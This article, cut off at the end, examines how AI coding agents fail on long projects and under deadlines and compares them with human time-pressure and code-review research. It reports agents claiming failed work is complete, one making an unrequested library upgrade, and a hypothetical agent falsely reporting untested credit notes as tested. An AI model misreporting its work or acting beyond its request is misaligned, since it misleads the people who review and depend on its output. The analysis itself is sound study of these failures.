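# How AI coding agents fail over long projects and under deadline pressure

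## What counts as a long project, a deadline and a failure

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it decides a task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Many developers now work with such agents for weeks or months on one piece of software, often towards a release date promised to a customer. Such work can go wrong in ways that a single small fix cannot, and human teams knew about several of these problems long before agents existed.

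### How a coding agent works

The model only produces text. A program called the harness gives it tools, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle OpenAI built. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, followed by the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool call and the harness returns control to the user.

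Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing tests. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again. The agent chooses whether to do that last run, and nothing in the basic loop checks its final message against the code. Unless the user supplies a check that must pass before the agent stops, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself", as Anthropic puts it.

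The harness determines the model's instructions, its tools and much of what it sees, so the same model can behave differently in another harness or in a later version of the same one. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed several releases of a harness named Qwen Code. The releases passed their own automated tests, but the resolve rate (the share of benchmark tasks for which the agent's final code passes the grading tests) and the amount of text the model consumed both changed substantially.

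Once the code seems to work, the edits go into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before anyone merges them into the project. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can create the branch, write the description and open the pull request, so review may be the first time a person looks closely at the change.

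### What carries over from one session to the next

Every model has a context window, the text it can take into account at once. The harness sends the conversation so far with each new request, so the window fills as the work goes on. Many current Claude models have room for a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Near the limit, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary.

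Compaction preserves some things more reliably than others. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, from disk after compaction. It also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently changed, but replaces any file longer than 5,000 tokens with only a reference to its location. An instruction that a developer typed at the start of the project survives only if the summary includes it.

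A new session is a sharper break because it starts without the earlier conversation, unless someone resumes the saved one. The agent has only what is on disk, which includes the code, its version history, and written notes, some of which the agent may have saved for itself. Code seldom records which options a team rejected or why, so the agent has to guess.

### Length as dependence

It is more useful to measure a project's length by how much later work depends on earlier decisions than by hours or lines of code. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two jobs. One hundred independent renames are a lot of work, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Moving a product to a new data layout may take only four stages (the layout, the code that stores data, the interface that other programs use, and those programs), but each stage depends on the one before.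 The paper argues that benchmarks should report the amount of work and the depth of dependency separately.

By that standard, a long project can fit into a day. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps. After the first step, the agent continues from the code as it left it and has to keep earlier behaviour working. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it through to version 5.5. In the tasks that started from scratch, agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each step after the first.

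An agent can also fail more often on a long project simply because it has more tasks to get right, which is easy to confuse with failures caused by the accumulated work. Peng and colleagues calculate that an agent that succeeds at 80% of single repairs will complete four independent repairs about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the accumulated work is probably causing failures too. This compounding could also account for part of the drop in comparisons such as the one in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), where scores fall from above 80% on isolated tasks to 38.03% in continuous work.

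### Four things that go by the name of deadline pressure

A hard cut-off stops a run at a fixed time, whether or not the agent has finished, and it affects results mostly by leaving work undone. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents had 60 seconds to write tests. The average pass rate was 10.5% for Java and 5.5% for Python, and it rose steeply with a longer time limit. With only 60 seconds, the agents had been running out of time to run and repair the tests they had written.

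A stated time limit is one mentioned in the agent's instructions, whether or not the run ever reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) separated its effect from that of the cut-off by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same aircraft-design task with a stated limit of either four hours or eight. The model scored 14.3 points higher (out of 100) with eight, although no run reached its limit and most of the eight-hour runs ended within four. The stated limit alone changed how much work the model did. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked the same hours and scored the same with a stated limit of eight hours or sixteen.

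Urgency wording means stating in a prompt that work is needed soon, without enforcing a time limit. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) phrased coding requests using eight human persuasion tactics and tried them on five open-weight models. Urgent phrasing was associated with less correct and less secure code. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested whether an urgent prompt makes agents more likely to act when their tools have withheld the evidence they need, and found no clear effect. With urgency, one agent acted in 18 of 43 cases instead of 23, another in 18 instead of 20, and a third in 23 of 42 both times. These differences were within the range of chance, but with about forty cases per agent, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

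Finally, there is pressure on the people or the firm using the agent. The release date may never appear in a prompt, but it affects the work by leading people to skip steps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gathers research in which shipping deadlines lead reviewers to read hastily, approve changes without scrutiny or leave them unread. Studies of human developers cover this in much more detail.

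These pressures work differently, so a result on one is weak evidence about the others. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly distinguishes real scarcity, where too little time remains for safety checks, from urgency that a user merely expresses. In the clearest demonstration, which comes from outside programming, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer under a time limit (*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*). Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4% of deals when they saw the limit once, at the start, and 32% when every turn showed the seconds remaining. They closed even more when every turn included a vague reminder to hurry. When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, they closed nearly every deal.

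Urgency helped those negotiators, but it was associated with worse code in the tests by Deaconu and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the negotiators were holding out too long, whereas coding agents tend to stop too soon. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of their time budget. An agent that already stops early has little to gain from being told to hurry. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, and the negotiation results come from 2025 models.

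### Five kinds of failure

Most of what goes wrong on long projects falls under one of five headings, and a single incident can belong to several.

- Broken earlier behaviour. Programmers call this a regression: a change breaks something which worked before. In one run that Zeng and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without any request to do so, and two web addresses in the application stopped leading where they used to.
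- Code that grows harder to change. The usual name is technical debt, the extra work that later changes will cost because of how earlier code was written. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical agent that speeds up a product catalogue by querying the database directly, against a design rule that all such queries go through one module. The code runs, passes its tests and is faster. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures the debt by its consequence, namely how much less later agents achieve on code that agents wrote.
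- Forgotten instructions or decisions. The agent acts against something the team settled earlier, because the text that settled it has dropped out of the context window or sits in a closed session.
- False reports that work is finished. In 52% of the failed steps that Zeng and colleagues sampled, the agent reported completion and named no gap. In another 26% it listed failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, which is a failure to finish but an honest report. "False" here implies no intent to deceive; agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. Practitioners know the problem too. The developer Simon Willison, whom *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes, warns that an agent may claim something works when it has never tested it.
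- Checking by people that falls behind. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes the bottleneck: writing code speeds up faster than the human stages needed to ship it. *Beyond the 'Diff'* adds a feedback loop, in which people who delegate the work lose their own picture of the system and then miss the next problem. That part is an argument, with no measurements of its own behind it.

### Five weeks with a billing tool

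In a hypothetical example, four people maintain a tool that sends monthly invoices in dollars. Their firm has promised a customer that by the Friday of week five the tool will also bill in euros and pounds, adjust the charge when someone changes plans mid-month, and issue credit notes. These features depend on each other. For instance, a credit note has to cancel an invoice to the cent, so it depends on how the invoice handled currency and rounding.

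In week one the agent adds the currencies. The lead developer tells the agent in the session to round every line of an invoice separately, because the accountant needs it. The agent does this correctly, but nobody copies the rule into CLAUDE.md.

In week two, the agent works on the mid-month changes. It copies the tax and rounding calculation into a new file instead of calling the existing one. All tests pass, and a colleague merges the code. The duplication is a common form of technical debt, because anyone who changes the tax rules now has to change them in two places.

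A different developer opens a new session in week three and asks the agent to add credit notes. The existing code rounds line by line, but nothing in it marks this as a rule, and the conversation containing the rule is closed. The agent rounds the total instead, a forgotten decision that leaves some credit notes a cent off their invoices.

In week four, someone notices the stray cents and asks for a repair. The agent fixes the rounding but also makes credit notes draw their numbers from the same series as invoices, which leaves gaps in the invoice numbers. The monthly export to the accountant has worked for two years, but it relies on there being no gaps, so it now leaves out every invoice after the first gap. No test covers the export, so the regression goes unnoticed.

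In week five the manager adds to the prompt that the work is urgent and must ship on Friday. The agent reports that credit notes work and have been tested in all three currencies. It has run only the dollar tests, so the report is false. By Thursday six pull requests are waiting for review, and one of them is 1,400 lines long. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites 200 lines an hour as the fastest pace for careful reading, so that pull request alone would take at least seven hours. The reviewer approves it after forty minutes. The tool ships on time even though checking has fallen behind.

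This team had two of the four kinds of deadline pressure. The people had a Friday deadline, and the manager's line counts as urgency wording. The agent had no stated time limit and no cut-off. The duplicated calculation and the lost rounding rule date from weeks when nobody was in a hurry, so the deadline can't explain every failure. The team can't know whether the urgent line contributed to the false report, because they ran that session only once.

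### What each kind of evidence can establish

An experiment could answer that question by running the same session many times, with and without the urgent line. It would show whether the line has an effect, but only for the models and tasks tested. A benchmark gives many agents the same tasks and usually grades them with hidden tests, which the agents can't see or run. This allows a fair comparison between agents, but it is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary work fails, because the tasks are selected. Cole and colleagues kept 26 of roughly 400 candidate tasks and rejected tasks on which a leading agent already scored well. Records from repositories and companies cover a lot of ordinary work, but teams that adopt agents differ from teams that don't, and the records omit faults that nobody notices. An account of a single project can trace a stray cent in a credit note back to a sentence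 somebody typed in week one. It proves that such a failure can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

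## What deadlines do to human developers

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) is a systematic review of 102 sources, selected from 5,414. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done per hour but produced lower-quality work.

That finding comes from a tally of far fewer than 102 papers. The tally includes only experiments and studies of company records that measured actual outcomes and tested them statistically. Seven papers found that efficiency improved under pressure, two found that it declined, and two found that some pressure helped but too much hurt. Nine papers found that quality declined, and three found that it improved. Differences that could easily be due to chance count as much as clear ones, and a few papers are counted on both sides because they measured more than one outcome.

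The meaning of "quality" also varies. In company records it usually means the number of defects or client satisfaction, while in experiments it often means a person's total output, such as the number of faults a tester found. Someone who stops early will usually find fewer faults, even if hurrying didn't affect their judgement. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that most of the loss in quality occurs because people under pressure have less time or use less of it.

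Studies of company records conflict on the effects of schedule pressure. In 58 projects that built process-control software, more pressure was associated with less total work. Langer and colleagues analysed another set of projects and found that pressure was associated with higher costs and less satisfied clients, even after allowing for project size. Kuutila and colleagues wrote to ask why but got no reply. A third study found no more defects in projects with expedited schedules than in others.

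Most of the models that companies use to predict costs also assume that compressing a schedule increases the total work. The experiments may differ because of their time scale. Hurried developers skip tests and reviews and finish sooner, but some of their errors have to be fixed months later, and a study that ends at delivery misses that extra work.

### Three theories of pressure

The simplest theory is the speed-accuracy trade-off: faster decisions tend to contain more errors. Biologists have observed it even in ants and bumblebees.

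The Yerkes-Dodson law, from the early twentieth century, holds that performance rises with arousal (how alert and keyed up someone is) up to a point and then falls. If deadlines raise arousal, people should perform better under a moderate deadline than under a slack or desperate one. The initial rise is hard to observe in the laboratory. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with auditing tasks in which performance only fell as pressure rose, and fell further on the more complex task. The experimenters noted that their setting may never have let people relax enough to perform badly.

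A third theory holds that the kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. Challenge pressure is the sense that finishing on time is important. Hindrance pressure comes from things like constant task switching or an impossible schedule. In a survey of 119 developers by Lohan and colleagues, challenge pressure was associated with better decisions, while hindrance pressure had no clear effect. However, *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) points out that the survey measured decision quality by how confident and united the team felt. A team that enjoys a challenge might feel that way about a bad decision too.

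### An experiment that rewarded speed

Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, tried to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having less time. They gave students the written requirements for a piece of software and asked them to design test cases from the document and list any defects in it, such as missing or contradictory rules. The software was a cash machine in one session and a web shop in the other. Half the students worked under pressure in the first session and the other half in the second. The experiment produced 97 observations from 54 students.

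Students in the pressure condition earned less course credit the longer they worked, but nobody faced a cut-off. The multiplier on their points fell from 1.8 after five minutes to 1.0 after 45 and 0.2 after 85. The sliding multiplier put similar pressure on fast and slow workers, which a fixed time limit would not have done.

The incentive made students feel more rushed and finish much sooner. Under pressure, they found 5.90 defects an hour, compared with 4.32 without it, and scored 32.51 points an hour on test design, compared with 22.74. Their totals changed little. They found an average of 4.32 defects instead of 4.77, a gap that chance alone would produce about a third of the time, and their test designs scored 23.61 instead of 23.50.

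Students who spent longer found more defects, but students who felt more rushed did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that time pressure reduces defect detection only by leaving less time, not by making people less capable. The evidence is suggestive, because the sample was too small to rule out a moderate loss from the pressure itself. Only about 3.6% of the course credit was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who fear for their jobs. The researchers recommend moderate pressure for limited periods, on well-structured and straightforward tasks.

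An earlier experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen found a clearer loss in manual testing. Testers with less time each found fewer defects, but they found more per hour. With their results pooled, several hurried testers would have found 71% more defects for the same total effort. Mäntylä and colleagues later acknowledged that the two groups had worked in unequal conditions.

### How far managers can cut a schedule

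Experiments last an hour or two, so evidence on whole projects has to come from company records. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) used records that an information technology firm collected between 1984 and 1994. It measured pressure as the share of the team's estimate that management cut, so if a team asked for 100 days and got 45, the pressure was 0.55.

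Projects took longest when pressure was very low or very high. On the fitted curve, projects were shortest at a cut of 55% and took the least total effort at a cut of 74%. Pressure had no significant effect on quality, which the researchers measured as lines of code per defect found in the final stages of testing.

Those percentages are a poor guide for managers because they are turning points of a curve fitted to what the researchers describe as a small sample, and because a team that expects cuts may pad its estimates. The quality measure also excludes defects found after the customer accepted the software.

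*Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009), a later study of 66 projects, confirmed only part of this. It separated pressure on the delivery date (schedule pressure) from pressure on the amount of work the project may use (budget pressure). Budget pressure produced the expected curve for both duration and effort, with the best results at moderate pressure. Schedule pressure did not produce this curve. Tighter dates went with shorter projects, and the study detected no point at which they began to backfire. Nan and Harter suggest that clients who took part in the development may have reduced the benefits of a tight date.

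Such records are limited evidence of how deadlines affect developers, because managers don't assign deadlines at random. Managers may cut the schedule most for teams they trust or work that looks easy, and those projects would have gone well anyway.

An uneven workload may do more harm than a heavy one. Cataldo analysed more than 200 projects at a company with teams around the world. He measured pressure by how much the number of completed tasks varied from month to month, assuming that developers were rushed in the months with more tasks. The expected number of defects was 47.1% higher for the most uneven workload than for the most even. Bad planning could cause both the crowded months and the defects, but the result at least suggests that a project's average pace can hide busy periods that matter for quality.

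### Which work suffers most

Time pressure seems to do more damage when the hard part is working out a correct method. A case study at one telecom company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for algorithmic defects, where the code computes something wrongly or inefficiently, and only 17% for missing or wrong features. In an experiment by Topi and colleagues, people who had less time to write database queries got fewer right and worked no faster. The experimenters concluded that participants had no good way to speed up. Kuutila and colleagues warn about time pressure in algorithmic work based on these two studies, but call the evidence partial.

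Studies disagree on how expertise changes the effect of time pressure. In accounting, professionals improved under time pressure while students got worse. In a software maintenance experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues, both more and less knowledgeable participants improved, and the less knowledgeable gained more (16% against 6%). Results from students in an experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues loosely fit the accounting pattern. Students with work experience found more defects under pressure (4.8 against 4.2) and those without it found fewer (4.1 against 5.1), but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

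Ramanujan and colleagues also found that pressure cut maintenance time by 20% when a program had no documentation and made no difference when it had some. Without documentation, people have to decide for themselves how much to investigate before changing anything, and under pressure they may investigate less.

### Austin's model of shortcuts

Developers in a hurry also sometimes lower quality on purpose. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a case at a manufacturing company where developers were late with software for a new plant. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, at a point when their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

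Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modelled how developers respond to deadlines as a game. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the game in full and tested it. Two developers report to one manager, and each gets a task with a deadline. With probability *p*, the deadline is impossible to meet with good work. A developer with an impossible deadline either admits the delay or takes a shortcut and appears to be on time. Neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.

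Three penalties determine the choice:

- *C* is the career cost of being late when the colleague appears to be on time. If both admit a delay, neither pays it.
- *Q*₁ is the cost to each developer, through the company's reputation, if one of them takes a shortcut.
- *Q*₂ is the larger cost to each if both do. Austin assumes that *C* is larger still.

Basten et al. used the values *C* = 4, *Q*₁ = 2 and *Q*₂ = 3. If the colleague is honest, a developer who admits a delay loses 4 only when the colleague has a realistic deadline, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is 4(1 − *p*). A developer who takes a shortcut loses 2 whatever happens. Admitting the delay is therefore at least as good when 4(1 − *p*) ≤ 2, or *p* ≥ 0.5. In general, the threshold for *p* is 1 − *Q*₁/*C*.

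In Austin's model, if 60% of deadlines are impossible, honest developers have no reason to take shortcuts, because being late is normal. If a manager adds slack until only 40% are impossible, being late becomes embarrassing again, and the model predicts a shortcut on every one of those 40%. Austin therefore recommends that managers add time to the estimates they plan with and subtract time from the deadlines they give developers, so that missing a deadline carries little stigma.

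Basten and colleagues tested the prediction on 48 students, who played the game for money and did no programming. Each student played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another.

| Impossible deadlines | Cost of admitting a delay | Cost of a shortcut | Predicted shortcuts | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 | 2 | all | 75% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2 | none | 42% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 2 | none | 44% |
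| 90% | 0.4 | 2 | none | 21% |

The costs assume an honest colleague. The last two columns give the share of impossible deadlines on which players took a shortcut. Shortcuts became rarer as impossible deadlines became more common, as Austin predicted, but players still took some at the threshold.

Distrust could explain the gap. An honest player whose partner cheats suffers the career penalty and part of the reputational penalty. With these penalties and *p* at 0.6, honesty is the better choice only if the partner would cheat on fewer than about 13% of impossible deadlines. At 0.9 the threshold is about 36%, so a player can distrust the partner much more and still do better by being honest.

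A second experiment weakens the practical case for making more deadlines impossible. In it, 124 students did small web-page programming tasks under the same penalties. The share of impossible deadlines that led to a shortcut fell from 57.5% to 39.7% as *p*, the probability that a deadline was impossible, rose from 0.4 to 0.9. But because many more deadlines were impossible, shortcuts rose from 26% to 36% of all tasks, which is the figure a customer would care about. Basten and colleagues warn that a policy of making nine deadlines in ten impossible might be unworkable, and that developers who talk to each other every day would see through it.

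The model also leaves out the chance of being caught, because Austin assumes that a manager can't trace a failure back to a shortcut. Suppose code review exposed half of all shortcuts, and a developer's penalty for an exposed shortcut was 4 instead of 2. The average penalty for a shortcut would then be 3, which is higher than the penalty for admitting the delay (2.4), even with only 40% of deadlines impossible. Better checking would achieve what Austin wanted from harsher deadlines, without anyone having to set a date they don't believe in.

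### Code in the days before a release

Edbert and colleagues looked for the effect of deadlines in the code itself. They studied 371 releases of eight open-source projects with regular release dates. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for poor patterns and estimates how many minutes it would take to fix them, on the last version of the code from each day. They grouped the intervals between releases by how the daily change in that estimate rose and fell.

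In half of the projects, technical debt clearly grew faster as releases approached. In Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, the growth rate peaked in 74% of the intervals between releases, typically close to the release. In Home Assistant, a home automation system with monthly releases, the rate dipped and then climbed towards the release in 56% of intervals. The other projects didn't show this pattern. In Django, a web framework, the rate tended to peak in the middle of the interval, and in Jenkins, which releases every week, it was most often flat.

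Edbert and colleagues found no evidence that the deadlines caused the debt, and there are two reasons to treat their measure with caution. First, they did not adjust for the amount of code. GitLab's developers saved changes unusually often in the week before 63% of releases, and more code brings more debt even if its quality stays the same. Second, the debt rate dipped and then climbed between releases, so it was also high just after the previous release, when the pressure should have eased.

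Defect reports are also hard to interpret. New bug reports surged in the week before 66% of GitLab's releases, but for Home Assistant the surge more often came in the week after. A report's date shows when somebody noticed the bug, which may be long after a developer introduced it, and a release puts the software in front of many more people who could notice bugs.

Frequent releases might reduce deadline pressure, because a feature that misses one release can wait for the next. In their 2017 review, Kuutila and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why Firefox did not have more bugs after it moved to rapid releases. However, bugs that the project described as "showstoppers" did increase.

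### What depends on a tired or worried person

Some of these mechanisms, including burnout and the pleasure of a challenge, need a human body. Fujigaki and Mori's studies of software engineers found that adrenaline rose before a deadline and that cortisol, a hormone associated with exhaustion, rose after long busy periods. A coding agent has no hormones, and this research gives no reason to expect it to tire over a week of work.

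The cause of the inverted U is less clear. Nan and colleagues attributed the far end of the curve to burnout, but their records contain dates, hours and defects, with no measure of how developers felt. The same curve could arise without arousal if teams with too little time skip checks and then have to redo work, while teams with too much time add features nobody asked for. Agents could therefore show the same curve for reasons unrelated to the Yerkes-Dodson law.

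A shortage of time is enough on its own to make developers skip checks. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. In another survey, lack of time or budget was the most common reason for not writing down why a team had chosen a design. A rounding rule like the one in the billing example gets lost this way, even when nobody is anxious. At a second telecom company, at least 12 teams each patched the same technical problem cheaply because none had the budget to fix it for everyone.

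Time pressure may also change how people test software. Testers tend to write more tests that confirm what the specification describes than tests that try to break it. In a first experiment with 42 graduate students, time pressure had no clear effect on this habit. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) pooled that experiment with three replications and found that pressure made the habit significantly worse. The cause might be stress, or it might be a shortage of time, since confirming tests usually come to mind first. Of these two explanations, only the shortage of time could apply to an agent that writes its own tests.

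Austin's developers worry about their careers, but his argument applies whenever appearing finished is rewarded and a manager can't see the quality of the work. Both conditions could hold for an agent whose training or instructions favour reporting success. His remedy, making lateness so common that nobody is ashamed of it, would transfer less well because an agent may feel no shame to begin with. Checks that expose shortcuts don't depend on whether the developer or agent is ashamed of being late.

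## What pair programming and code review catch

Human teams commonly use pair programming and code review to have a second person check code. In pair programming, two developers work on one task together, usually with one typing while the other watches, asks questions and suggests changes. In code review, the second person checks a change only after the author has finished it. A coding agent can take either role in both practices. Whether it can replace the human partner depends on what that partner contributes.

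### Two people on one task

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of published experiments that compared pairs with people working alone. Pairs did slightly better work and finished noticeably sooner, but they used more effort, because each hour of pair work takes two hours of labour. If a job takes one developer ten hours and a pair seven, the pair finishes three hours earlier but uses four more hours of labour.

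The results varied a lot between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team. Hannay and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when experiments with disappointing results stay unpublished. If that happened here, the true benefits are probably smaller than the published ones.

Some of the variation comes from task difficulty. *What Makes Pair Programming a Success (or a Failure)?*, which collects research on the conditions for successful pairing, reports that Hannay and colleagues found pairs finished simple tasks sooner but did them less well. On complex tasks, pairs did better work but needed considerably more effort.

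Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies for a day each. Working as 98 pairs and 99 individuals, the consultants made changes to either a simpler or a more complex system. Overall, pairs were not significantly faster or more often correct than individuals, and they needed 84% more effort.

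On the complex system, pairs had a 48% higher proportion of correct solutions than individuals, with no significant difference in time. On the simple system, pairs took 20% less time, with no significant difference in correctness. The time savings on the simple system went mainly to intermediate and senior developers, while the gains in correctness on the complex system went mainly to junior developers. A plausible reason is that experienced developers already got most of the hard changes right alone, which left little for a partner to catch.

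The individuals' results came from an earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, and the groups may have differed in other ways. One day is also too short for two people to get used to each other.

Vanhanen and Lassenius randomly formed three teams that worked in pairs and two whose members worked alone, and gave each team 400 hours for the same project. Pairing took considerably more effort than working alone on the first tasks, but only slightly more or slightly less on later ones. Because of the slow start, the pair teams were less productive over the whole project.

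The pair teams wrote code with fewer defects, but the software they delivered had more. They tested the finished system less carefully, perhaps because they relied too much on the checks their partners had done during coding. Five teams are too few to show how common this is, but the result matters for long projects because a check at one stage can make people less careful at the next.

### What reviewers comment on

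In a 2012 survey at Microsoft, 44% of 873 programmers and testers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared that aim with what reviewers wrote. They took a random sample of 200 discussions from the company's review tool and sorted the 570 comments by subject.

Only 78 comments (14%) were about defects. Another 165 suggested improvements that don't affect correctness, such as removing unused code or making code easier to read. Of the comments on defects, 65 were about logic, mostly simple slips such as a missed special case. Six were about high-level problems and five were about security.

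These figures don't measure how many defects reviewers missed. They also count all comments equally, though a single comment about a security hole may matter more than fifty about unused code. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any defect that an author fixed without replying.

Bacchelli and Bird say reviewers make few deeper comments because it is hard to understand someone else's change. Questions and answers about what a change was for made up the second-largest group of comments. In the survey, 91% of respondents said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. Respondents also said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Reviewers who don't understand a change can still comment on its formatting,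 and one senior developer had often seen colleagues do so while missing security problems.

The change to invoice numbers in the billing example might have looked perfectly reasonable to any reviewer who didn't know about the export.

### Reviewed code and later defects

If review prevents defects, components that get less of it should have more defects after release, other things being equal. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for this pattern in four releases of three open-source projects: two of Qt, an application framework, and one each of the graphics and imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. They treated each folder of code as a component and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their statistical models allowed for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size,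 its earlier defects and how many people had made only occasional changes to it.

Coverage, the share of changes that went through review, helped explain later defects in two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component if reviewers had covered less than 60% of its changes. The 60% figure is less precise than it sounds, because the researchers rounded every fraction up, so a prediction of a tenth of a defect counts as one.

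Many fully reviewed components still had defects. In Qt 5.0.0, reviewers had covered every change in 87% of the components with defects, slightly less than the 90% for all components. The gap was wider in Qt 5.1.0, at 70% against 88%. In ITK, full review coverage was more common among components with defects (83%) than among all components (57%), although only 24 ITK components had defects.

McIntosh and colleagues then examined how much attention changes had received in fully reviewed components. In all three releases with enough data, components had more defects if more of their changes were approved without discussion. Self-approval, where only the author of a change approves it, was associated with defects in one release, and reviewing faster than 200 lines an hour was associated with them in another. The largest estimate was five additional defects for a Qt 5.0.0 component in which at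 least 84% of the changes were self-approved. A longer version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also examined reviewers' expertise and reported a significant link between it and defects.

Later work casts doubt on these links. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which of several overlapping measures the researchers kept in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. McIntosh discussed the results with the researchers and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones, such as earlier defects.

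Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a model that maps how all the measures depend on one another instead of treating defects as the only outcome. They found no direct link between review and later defects. Undiscussed changes, for example, tended to occur in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

These records can't establish that extra review prevents defects, but a real benefit would also be hard to detect in them. Chrome requires review of every change, and nearly all of Qt's components had full review coverage, so there was little unreviewed code for comparison. Teams may also review their most fragile code most carefully, which would link careful review to more defects even if it prevented some.

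### How fast people can read

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) has more direct data on how many defects a review removes. It covers two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written by developers following the Personal Software Process, in which people keep detailed records of their own work. Reading speed affected the share of defects that reviews removed, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

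The developers were reviewing their own work, so they already knew what it was for. Someone else might need to read more slowly to find as many defects. Even at the recommended speed, the developers missed a substantial share of the defects, which is a reason to test code as well as review it.

Industry advice allows a somewhat faster pace. A study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco suggests keeping each review to 200 to 400 lines and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. CMCrossroads published the study, which came from the company that sold the review software.

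### Four conditions, applied to an agent

The human studies suggest that a second person helps most when they know the design, have time to read, get changes small enough to follow, and object when something looks wrong. None varied all four, and all concern people checking other people's work, so any conclusion about agents is partly inference.

An agent can read far more of a project's code in an hour than a colleague can, which should help with unfamiliar files. But the reviewers at Microsoft struggled mostly to understand why a change was made, and they reported talking to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. If the author was an agent whose session has closed, there may be nobody to ask. A human partner who had sat through week one of the billing project might have remembered the accountant's rounding rule in week three.

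The limit of 200 lines an hour comes from human readers, and nothing suggests that it applies to a language model. An agent's review depends more on whether the relevant files fit in its context window and whether it runs the code as well as reading it. When the agent writes the code, however, the developer has to review it, and the human limit applies.

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* found that open-source review relied on experts who gave quick, regular feedback on small changes in their own areas. Keeping changes small is the easiest of these conditions to meet, because a team can instruct an agent to split its work into small pieces. Splitting helps less when the pieces depend on each other, since a reviewer may approve several changes that are each sensible without noticing that they conflict.

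Whether an agent will object is the hardest condition to judge. An agent has no colleague to offend, and a developer can ask it for criticism at any time. But in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, agents often declared their own failed work complete without naming a gap, so their approval of other work may be unreliable too. An experiment with teams of agents tested whether they would catch and correct a failure that no single agent had been made responsible for.

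### Agents checking other agents

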